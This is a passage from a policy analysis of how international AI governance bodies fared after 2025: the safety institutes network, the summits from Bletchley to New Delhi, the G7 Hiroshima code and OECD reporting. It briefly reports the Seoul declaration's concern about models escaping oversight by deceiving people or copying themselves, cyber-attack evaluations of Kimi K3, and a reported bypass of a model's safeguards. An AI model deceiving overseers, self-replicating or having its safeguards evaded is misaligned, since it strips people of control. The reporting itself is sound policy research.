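The reasons the institutes give for their work have changed more. The founders wanted to reduce harm, although they also mentioned innovation and the benefits of AI. In the two British accounts of the San Diego and Seoul meetings, the word "safety" appears only in the names of institutes. The institutes now mainly argue that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that good measurement builds trust. The same tests can serve either aim, so the change is partly in presentation. But a network that exists to build trust has less reason to tell governments that a model is too dangerous to release.

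Inclusion has also become less prominent. Kenya remains a member, but the British accounts do not list helping countries at every level of development among the priorities.

Joint testing seems to have stopped, or at least become less visible. In July 2025, UK AISI reported a joint exercise in which institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber risks. Its blog lists no later Network exercise through October 2026. This matters because joint tests require members to commit staff and work through their differences in practice, while a few active institutes can produce guidance.

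All ten founding members, including the United States, were still listed in July 2026. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting omits who represented each government, so it is hard to tell how seriously the US government takes the Network. American technical work still seems to matter, since the guidance builds mainly on a NIST document and the American institute published a joint test with Britain in the same week.

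Network meetings held alongside research conferences also cost little, because many of the specialists would travel there anyway. Even a government that expects little from the Network can therefore afford to keep it going.

Britain has also added bilateral agreements. In 2026 it deepened its institute's partnership with Australia's and made a joint statement on AI safety and security with Germany, which takes part in the Network only through the EU. Shared software is a less formal tie but may be just as important. Several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, the free testing software that UK AISI released in 2024, so their staff can easily exchange tests written in it.

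### From testing Claude to testing Kimi

Joint work by Britain and the United States gives the closest comparison of before and after the policy shift. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. Before the change of president, they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The institutes tested both American models before release.

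The institutes' next well-documented joint evaluation, in July 2026, was of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their preliminary findings on 23 July.

They tested only cyber abilities, using two main tests. The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. As in the American institute's own test of GLM-5.2, a model scores points for each stage of an attack it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, according to CAISI (2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

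The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Testers ran Kimi K3 on it ten times.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Most capable American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two best American models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

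The simulation is easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody defends the network and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited which tests the institutes could run, so they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability only on ExploitBench. The broad ranking is still convincing, since the three groups of models came in the same order on both tests.

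### What the change of target means

The choice of Kimi K3 fits the American institute's new job of tracking Chinese AI. The 2024 tests could help a developer make a model safer before release. The two governments mainly learned from the 2026 assessment how far a rival had advanced and what attackers might soon be able to use.

That doesn't make it a purely American project. In February 2025 Kyle had told UK AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Open-weight models are a reasonable worry for a safety institute because, once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw them or repair their safeguards. UK AISI also had its own evidence that this was becoming more urgent. In the summer of 2026 it found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

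What the institutes tested changed less than what they published. They ran American models for comparison, with some safeguards switched off, so both governments were still measuring those models. Britain also published its own cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026. But Britain and the United States no longer published joint reports whose main subject was an American model.

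The partnership survived, and cooperation between the specialists was steadier than relations between their governments. Staff in both countries combined their tests and agreed on findings within a week of a model's release. They did this 13 months after Lutnick had told the American side to oppose foreign regulation, and two months before the White House asked companies to keep new models from the British side.

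### How Britain's institute and the Network score

| Measure | UK AISI, by early December 2026 | The Network, by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal survival | Strong: renamed but never dissolved | Strong: renamed but never dissolved |
| Membership | Does not apply to a national office | Strong on paper: the same ten members, though the United States no longer leads |
| Money and staff | Fairly strong: £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, after a small cut | Weak: it still relies on its members' staff |
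| Output | Strong: more than 30 models tested by the end of 2025, with regular public reports since | Mixed: new guidance, but no joint exercise on UK AISI's list since July 2025 |
| Access to AI models | Strong but insecure: restored in October after the White House interrupted it | Weak: access belongs to individual members, who need not share it |
| Fidelity to purpose | Strong: bias and free speech are out, but misuse and loss of control remain | Partial: common testing practices remain, while the stated aim has moved from safety to measurement and trust |

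UK AISI has come close to full functional survival, and its one serious weakness is access. The Network is harder to judge because it had done so little before 2025. It has produced more written guidance under British coordination than it did in about a year under the American chair, so it is not a zombie institution. But writing guidance requires much less of governments than testing models together, and the Network has not yet had to do anything that the United States opposed. Its members' next task is to agree on how to test AI agents, which will challenge the Network more if they need early access to American models.

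## What happened to the AI summits?

The summits have continued, but their subject has changed. The fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, attracted far more signatures than the first, and governments have volunteered to host the next two. The summits had seemed the easiest of these institutions to abandon, because they had no staff to defend them and the Trump administration had rejected their original aim, which Time described as coordinating action against threats from advanced AI.

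### From "catastrophic harm" to "security aspects"

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Host | Britain | South Korea, with Britain | France, with India | India |
| Who endorsed the text | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined in 2024) | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
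| Severe risk in the text | Central | Most detailed | Absent | Absent |
| Company commitments | None in the declaration | Sixteen companies promised safety frameworks | None in the statement, which notes the earlier ones | Publish data on how people use AI, and test models in more languages |
| United States | Sent the vice president and signed | Signed both texts | Sent the vice president and refused to sign | Sent the president's science adviser and endorsed |

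The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focused on severe risk. The governments at Bletchley recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", intended or not, from the most capable models. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned problems of control, in which a model does not do what people want, and looked forward to further "AI Safety Summits".

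In Seoul, ministers described these dangers more precisely. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names two abilities that could make a model a severe risk. These are giving real help to groups that want chemical or biological weapons, and escaping human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China had signed at Bletchley but is on neither of the Seoul lists.

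The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has one paragraph on "Trust and Safety", in which governments praised the first two summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing only one risk, the risk to "information integrity". Most of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy use and development.

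Governments left severe risk out of the New Delhi declaration even more completely. The text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". The closest it comes to the subject is a section on "secure and trusted AI", where governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

### Why two governments refused to sign in Paris

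Only Britain explained its refusal. Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

The prime minister's office denied that Britain was following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025). In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with in the text.

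Britain had founded the series to discuss severe risks, so it had good reason to find the Paris statement thin. But a year later it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is thinner on both points Britain had raised. It does not contain the word "governance" or discuss threats to national security. Perhaps Britain had lowered its expectations by then, or perhaps in 2025 it cared more about staying close to the new American administration than it admitted.

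The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons for refusing, but suggested that they were the opposite of Britain's. Britain wanted more on governance and security, while Vance warned in his speech at the summit against too much regulation. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, many observers suspected that the administration disliked the wording on diversity and inclusion. The Independent cited reports that American officials had questioned the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI".

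They could also have objected to the statement's references to gender equality and the UN's development goals, or to its signatories reaffirming their commitment to a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. The UN passages may well have mattered as much as the ones on inclusion, given what Kratsios told the Security Council seven months later.

Other governments signed despite the refusal. The first list of signatories has 58 countries, slightly fewer than the "more than 60 nations" that the Associated Press reported, and it includes China and every G7 member except Britain and the United States. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are the other four countries from the Bletchley list that are missing. The summits could therefore produce a widely supported text without the United States, though the text committed its signatories to very little.

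### Why the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration

Reports differ on the number of endorsements, partly because more governments joined after the summit and partly because some counted organisations as countries. There were 88 endorsements on 21 February 2026, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) specified that these came from 86 countries and two international organisations.

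Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total to 91, made up of 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) wrongly called all 91 nations in its headline. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU, leaving out the fund. One more country joined later, so the Indian ministry's list now has 90 countries and the two organisations. It includes the United States, China and the whole of the G7.

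The wording made it easy to join. Governments agreed to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". They mostly chose to "take note of" new projects rather than promise to join them, and they described several as "voluntary and non-binding". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes the American endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept such loose cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies.

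That can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement wasn't binding either. Unlike the Paris statement, the New Delhi declaration does not mention human rights, gender equality or the UN's plans for AI, or use the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". Its main theme is helping all countries to "develop, adopt and deploy AI". This suited the US government, which wanted to sell them American technology.

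Kratsios led the American delegation, which included senior officials from the State and Commerce Departments, and used the summit to promote those exports. He announced new financing for poorer countries that buy American AI, and a branch of the Peace Corps to help them use it (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In his speech there, he again rejected global governance of AI (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that it was "much more than cosmetic", because other international meetings, such as the UN's dialogue, still had what he called an atmosphere of fear.

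The United States also got other things it wanted from India. The two governments issued their own declaration, promising an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation" (The Daily Tribune, *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*). India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The United States gave up almost nothing by signing the host's declaration, and refusing to sign it in the same week as these agreements would have been awkward.

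It is unclear whether India wrote the text to suit Washington. The key phrases were already in a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met (Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)), so negotiators didn't add them at the last minute to win over the Americans. But that draft was a revision, so someone may have asked for the changes earlier.

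India also had a reason to prefer a vague text. It wanted as many signatures as possible, and it delayed publication to collect more. The final list includes Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel. It would be difficult to get all four to agree to a demanding text.

An endorsement is also weak evidence that a government takes part in the series. One participant said Chinese attendance in New Delhi was "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year (*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*). The United States sent its vice president to Bletchley and Paris but a White House adviser to New Delhi. If the seniority of delegates is a good measure of interest, as Gray suggests, the United States was less interested in the summit in 2026 than in 2025, even though it signed more readily.

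### The change of subject began before 2025

The summits began to move away from safety while President Biden was still in office. The word "safety" was no longer in the title of the Seoul summit, where leaders gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. In the Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024, they also looked forward to the "AI Action Summit" in France. The United States signed the declaration almost six months before Trump won the election.

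France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. Their working group on governance met for seven months beforehand, so it must have begun around July 2024. According to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group brought together 29 states along with international organisations, companies and civil society groups. It treated safety frameworks as one governance topic among many.

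The new title did not require the summit to drop severe risk, though. The ministers in Seoul already knew the title and still expected to have proposals for thresholds by the time the summit met. So the important change came between May 2024 and February 2025, and Trump was president for only the last three weeks of that period. France may have softened the text in the hope of an American signature, but it kept passages on gender equality and the UN that the Trump administration was unlikely to accept. The French and Indian organisers were probably more responsible than Washington for what the Paris statement left out.

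The origins of "impact" are less clear, but India had strong reasons of its own to choose it. India was the first host from the Global South, and it had already co-chaired a summit whose first listed priority was wider access to AI. Brookings attributes the new emphasis to a fear in much of the world that economic barriers, regulation or systems that don't fit local needs will shut people out of AI's benefits. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) describes a gradual shift, in which Paris widened the agenda and New Delhi concentrated on adoption and development.

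American influence is more plausible in the details of the New Delhi text, such as the use of "secure" instead of "safe" and the praise for voluntary, industry-led measures. But several of the remaining governments also wanted to use the summits for something new, so the United States cannot be the only cause of the change, and the summits are a poor test of the persistence claim.

### What the earlier summits left behind

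In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. These documents describe how a developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Several leading developers had published one by the deadline, but the promise can't explain all of them, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, before the Seoul summit. Meta released its framework about a week before the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect.

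Governments showed little interest in checking the rest. The Paris text only notes that the commitments exist, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention them. Neither reports how many of the sixteen companies had kept their word. Voluntary promises work mainly because breaking them is embarrassing, but companies avoid that embarrassment if governments don't ask about the promises at the next summit.

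According to Nolan, the Indian firms and global developers that signed the New Delhi commitments agreed to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their AI systems, to help researchers and governments study AI's effects on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to test their models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. Both commitments could be useful, but neither concerns dangerous capabilities. The second may not change much, because companies already have commercial reasons to make their products work well in more languages.

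Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that people in the corridors were discussing child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

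The International AI Safety Report has lasted better than the governments' own work on severe risk. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, where ministers welcomed it and resolved to support future editions. Britain released a new edition before the New Delhi summit, and Bengio presented it there, according to Brookings. It covers AI agents, testing methods, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to take a particular precaution if its model shows a particular ability. The experts were therefore still working on the problem that ministers had taken up in Seoul and later dropped.

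The summits no longer give the report much support. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it, and in Paris governments backed the UN's planned scientific panel instead. The report's most dependable supporter is Britain, which provides its secretariat. This fits the realist expectation that work Washington has rejected will continue where another capable state pays for it. One government can also keep a report going much more easily than a summit, because the experts can write it whether or not other leaders are interested.

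### Plans for Geneva

On 25 June 2025, four months after the American refusal in Paris, Switzerland decided to bid for the 2027 summit (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). The Swiss president confirmed the plan in New Delhi and said that the United Arab Emirates would host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). These offers are better evidence of demand for the summits than another long list of signatures, because a host has to spend money and risks an embarrassing failure.

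The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to encourage "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" (Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). The word "safe" is back, though only in the second priority. The Swiss government also describes the series as being about AI "governance", a word that India had kept out of its declaration. It has deliberately kept the agenda flexible so that it can respond to new developments. Companies, researchers and civil society will be able to contribute at smaller events beforehand.

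Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, has said that Switzerland wants developing countries to take part and governance that works in practice (La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026)). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in overall charge. She knows how to get many governments to support a shared scientific project, but she has less than a year to prepare a two-day meeting, without the treaty and permanent staff that CERN has.

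The government expects the summit to cost nearly 6 million Swiss francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). That is about a tenth of what Britain spends each year on its testing institute. Sponsors may contribute, but the government has ruled out letting them influence the agenda or the political results. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls the budget rather small, but Rösti is confident that the summit will succeed.

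Money is probably not the main difficulty. Writing in *Parldigi direkt*, Andrey (2026), a Swiss member of parliament, warned in November that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo. He wrote that AI systems were becoming more powerful within weeks and months. The last two summits show how easily governments can agree on a text that requires nothing of them.

### Is it still the same series?

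The case for continuity is that each summit grew out of the one before. Britain helped run the Seoul summit, India helped run the one in Paris before hosting its own, and Switzerland arranged to work with India and the United Arab Emirates. Leaders still attend, and the Swiss government counts Geneva as the fifth summit in the series. On this view, the host has always chosen the agenda, so a change of subject is normal.

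The argument that the summits did not survive is that they changed so much between Bletchley and New Delhi. The first summit was a closed meeting about risk. India admitted 300,000 people to its summit, and ministers expected more than $200 billion of investment in the country over the following two years. Brookings called the event "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", and some policymakers told Nolan much the same.

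Each summit host inherits diplomatic contacts and an invitation that presidents and prime ministers are used to accepting, but no staff or testing methods. These assets are very general in Wallander's sense, because leaders can meet about anything. India relied on them, so by the test applied to the American institute, the summits were converted rather than replaced, though they had few assets to convert.

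The summits still take place, but they no longer serve their founding purpose. Two declarations in a row have ignored severe risk, and neither includes the work on thresholds. Judged by that purpose, the summits could fairly be called a zombie institution, though they are flourishing by the standard of what recent hosts wanted.

The meetings' survival matters mainly because a later host could return their focus to safety without building a new forum. Switzerland has left this option open, but the larger membership could make it harder. In 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Swiss may now need wording that also satisfies Russia, Iran and an American administration that rejects global governance.

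## Why did the G7 and OECD processes continue?

The G7's Hiroshima process had about as little protection as the summits, and in July 2025 the Trump administration criticised codes of conduct like the G7's. But ten months later, the United States attended a G7 meeting at which ministers praised the system for monitoring the Hiroshima code. The OECD runs that system, and the OECD's permanent staff are a large part of why the process continues. The G7's leaders had meanwhile become more concerned with who would get access to the most powerful American models.

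### What the code asks of developers

The Hiroshima code is voluntary and applies to organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Perset and Fialho Esposito, who analysed the first companies' reports for the OECD, looked at six areas of practice, which follow the code:

- **Risk management:** finding, assessing and reducing a system's risks.
- **Transparency:** telling the public what a system can do and where it falls short.
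- **Governance:** having internal policies on risk and sharing information about incidents.
- **Content authentication:** helping people to recognise text, images and video made by AI.
- **Safety research:** investing in ways to make AI safer.
- **Global interests:** using AI on shared problems such as health and education.

The code leaves most of the details to each developer. Unlike the Seoul commitments, it does not require a company to set a threshold for severe risk. The leading developers were probably already doing much of what the code covers, so it was easy to support.

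### From adoption to access

G7 leaders discussed AI at Kananaskis, in Canada, in June 2025 and again at Evian, in France, a year later. Trump attended both summits.

| | Kananaskis, June 2025 | Evian, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main text on AI | A separate statement, "AI for Prosperity" | A paragraph in a statement on economic growth |
| Hiroshima process | Named several times, mainly as a way to build trust | Not mentioned |
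| Safety | "Safe" appears only in the name of an earlier plan | Appears in a separate call on protecting children online |
| Risks | Disruption, exclusion and pressure on energy grids | Frontier models, especially in finance and cybersecurity |
| Commitments | Help governments and smaller firms adopt AI, and plan for its energy needs | Have finance and cyber officials discuss the risks and share information |

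At Kananaskis, the leaders gave the Hiroshima process a new purpose. In their statement (G7, 2025), they planned to use its results to build trust, so that smaller firms would adopt AI and their customers would accept it. They also promised to raise awareness of the OECD's reporting system. The process had originally promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but the leaders now wrote of "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" AI.

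The G7's attention to AI has always been uneven. The G7 Research Group, at the University of Toronto, counts 24 commitments on AI at the Charlevoix summit in 2018, during Trump's first term, 21 of them about risks. Leaders made only two more over the next four summits, then six at Hiroshima in 2023, 25 in Italy in 2024 and 47 at Kananaskis. Since the summit that started the Hiroshima process produced only six, the 47 at Kananaskis don't show that the process had become stronger.

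*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) reports that compliance with the digital commitments from the Kananaskis summit averaged 91%, with the United States at 84%. These figures don't show that the G7 changed US policy, because most of the AI commitments were to encourage adoption, which the administration already wanted.

### The ministers return to risk

The G7's technology ministers gave the process stronger support in Paris on 29 May 2026. In their declaration (G7, 2026), they recognised that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They commended the revised reporting system and planned talks, involving the OECD and Network members, on making risk assessments easier to compare. They also looked forward to the US presidency of the G7 in 2027.

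The United States took part in the meeting, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. CP24 (2026) reported that a key dispute with the Americans was over AI's energy impact, which the final text covers only in terms of energy consumption. Since American officials were prepared to argue over wording they disliked, they probably found the passage on the Hiroshima process acceptable, perhaps because the ministers tied it to innovation and adoption.

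The leaders did not take up this passage when they met in Evian less than three weeks later. They issued nine documents, and *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) lists the institutions named in them. The OECD appears six times, and the Hiroshima process does not appear.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) contains the main passage on AI. Leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They also asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate". The leaders made both requests in response to recent advances in frontier models, a subject the Kananaskis statement did not cover. They had therefore returned to frontier risk, but did not use the process the G7 had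 created for it.

In another Evian text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, leaders supported "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI, but only to measure its effects on children's safety. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes the phrase without that limit, which makes it sound as if leaders had agreed to common testing of AI models in general.

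### The American ban behind the Evian talks

On 12 June 2026, three days before the summit opened, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The export control directive applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

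The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration of the method, which found a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it had tested the safeguards with the US government and UK AISI before the release.

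The ban alarmed America's allies. Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina (2026) reported in *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* that the allies realised they too could lose the most advanced American technology without warning. European banks had not yet received Mythos, although experts feared that attackers could use such a model against them.

At the opening dinner, several delegates discussed a possible exemption from the ban with American officials, mainly Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It would cover a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) bases this account on three diplomatic sources, one of whom said that leaders planned no statement on the subject.

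On the last day, the leaders had a working lunch with AI executives, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Bitter, the guests included the heads of leading AI companies from every G7 country and one from India, and they discussed access to frontier models. Kirton found only one earlier summit, Deauville in 2011, where G7 leaders had met business representatives in a formal session. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that both sides would benefit if the EU used the best AI models. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

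Washington soon eased the ban. In late June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The company announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions on both models. But Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

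The idea then became an American programme for companies. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By September, companies in the "trusted partner" programme got access to models before their public release, but outsiders found the programme's rules unclear, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

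Being a G7 member brought no guarantee of access either, as Britain's testing institute found that same month.

### A new use for the G7

Very little of this continued the Hiroshima process. The code covers how developers should reduce risk and how much they should tell the public. The trusted-partners talks were about who could use the models, which the US government could decide without the G7. The commerce secretary and the leaders themselves handled access, while the Hiroshima process remained with technology ministers and the OECD.

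Layering fits best among Mahoney and Thelen's types of change, because G7 governments added new work and left the old process in place. But the lack of attention from leaders makes the process weaker, because technology ministers have less power than presidents and prime ministers to persuade a reluctant company to use the reporting system.

Bitter argues that the G7 has become the main forum where leading economies and the most powerful AI companies coordinate. If so, that is largely because the United States controls access to what the other members need. This fits the realist view that states use an institution when it helps them deal with a powerful member. The leaders could have held the same talks without the Hiroshima code.

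### Why the OECD's text is hard to undo

The process also had a base at the OECD, whose own AI Principles were older and better protected. Member governments developed the principles through what is now called the Digital Policy Committee. In May 2018 the committee agreed to set up an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then prepared a draft, approved it in March and sent it to the OECD Council, where ministers adopted it in May, according to the OECD.

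Revisions go through the same committee and Council. In November 2023, members updated the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI. The committee had to report on the Principles after five years and must report regularly after that. Its first report led to the broader revision of May 2024, when ministers added passages on misinformation, deliberate misuse and the environment. They also called for ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves harmfully.

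Recommendations normally need the agreement of every OECD member, so the United States could block a new revision but could not rewrite the existing text alone. The Principles call for action to reduce gender inequality and protect the environment, and American officials had reportedly objected to much milder language in Paris in 2025. The Paris text was new, so they could refuse to sign it. Removing similar wording from the Principles would require negotiating with more than thirty governments.

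The administration also had less reason to attack the Principles than most of the later AI texts, because Trump's first administration had backed them in 2019. They included investment in AI research and a favourable environment for innovation, which were still American aims in 2025. The survival of the Principles is therefore weak evidence that an institution can outlast its founders' interests, since the United States, one of the founders, still had many of the same interests.

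### Permanent staff and a rotating presidency

Each year's G7 host brings its own officials and priorities. The OECD has a permanent secretariat with its own budget, and the United States is the largest contributor. The OECD's Digital Policy Committee has had a working party on AI governance since 2022. The OECD also runs an online observatory that tracks national AI policies.

Under Italy's presidency in 2024, G7 governments asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries, launched the reporting system in February 2025 under Canada's presidency, and revised it in 2026 under France's. Each host could take credit for some progress, while the OECD's staff provided continuity. This fits the evidence that organisations with more staff tend to last longer, and shows that a process without its own staff can rely on another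 organisation's.

The OECD had absorbed another AI body shortly before the 2025 shift. In 2018, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, which became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2020. The United States joined during Trump's first term. In July 2024, GPAI's members and the OECD combined their AI work in one partnership, which kept the GPAI name and includes countries outside the OECD, such as India.

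Eilstrup-Sangiovanni would count a merger like this as one way an organisation can cease to exist, but much of GPAI's work continues. The OECD's current programme with GPAI includes research on AI agents, data on computing capacity, and a toolkit to help governments design AI policies. The merger cannot have been a response to Trump's second term, but it may have made GPAI less exposed, because a government can leave a small partnership more easily than the OECD.

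### How the reporting system works

The OECD explains the rules in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A report goes through four steps:

1. An organisation in an eligible country answers every question and confirms that, as far as it knows, its answers are accurate.
2. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered everything and that its links work. They may request supporting information that remains private, but they do not verify the substance of the answers.
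3. The OECD publishes the full report and adds the organisation to a public list. Being on the list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.
4. The organisation reports again within 12 months. The OECD can remove it from the list if it misses the deadline, gives inaccurate information or acts in ways that contradict its report.

The main weakness is that companies' answers are not verified. The OECD can remove a company from the list for giving false answers, but a journalist, competitor or former employee would probably have to expose them first. A company that is removed suffers only some embarrassment.

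### Which American companies took part?

Thirteen companies, including six large American ones, had promised to take part when the OECD launched the reporting system on 7 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Vance gave his speech in Paris four days later, but five of the six American companies were still among the first 19 organisations to report, as listed in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

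When the OECD launched the revised version in May 2026, more than 50 organisations promised to use it. The OECD's published list includes 12 of the first 19 (OECD, 2026).

| American company | Promised to report, February 2025 | Among the first 19 to report | Promised to use version 2.0, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
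| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Salesforce | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | No |
| xAI | No | No | No |

The organisations listed for 2026 have only promised to report, so the jump from 25 to more than 50 overstates the growth if some never do. Anthropic and Google have not necessarily left, since organisations can report at any time without promising to first. But both are leading frontier developers, and if they stopped reporting, dozens of new participants could not make up for the loss.

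The list has also become much less focused on frontier AI. Many of the new names are small French companies, presumably because France was hosting the G7. Others include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Fayston Preparatory School took part in the first round and has promised to report again.

The OECD wanted this broader membership. It designed version 2.0 to be easier for small firms, with different questions for model developers, companies that build applications and companies that use AI. It also added questions that account for AI agents. According to the OECD (2026), its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, expected greater openness to encourage AI adoption. This resembles the argument made at Kananaskis and the one the testing institutes now make for their own network.

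### What the reports disclose

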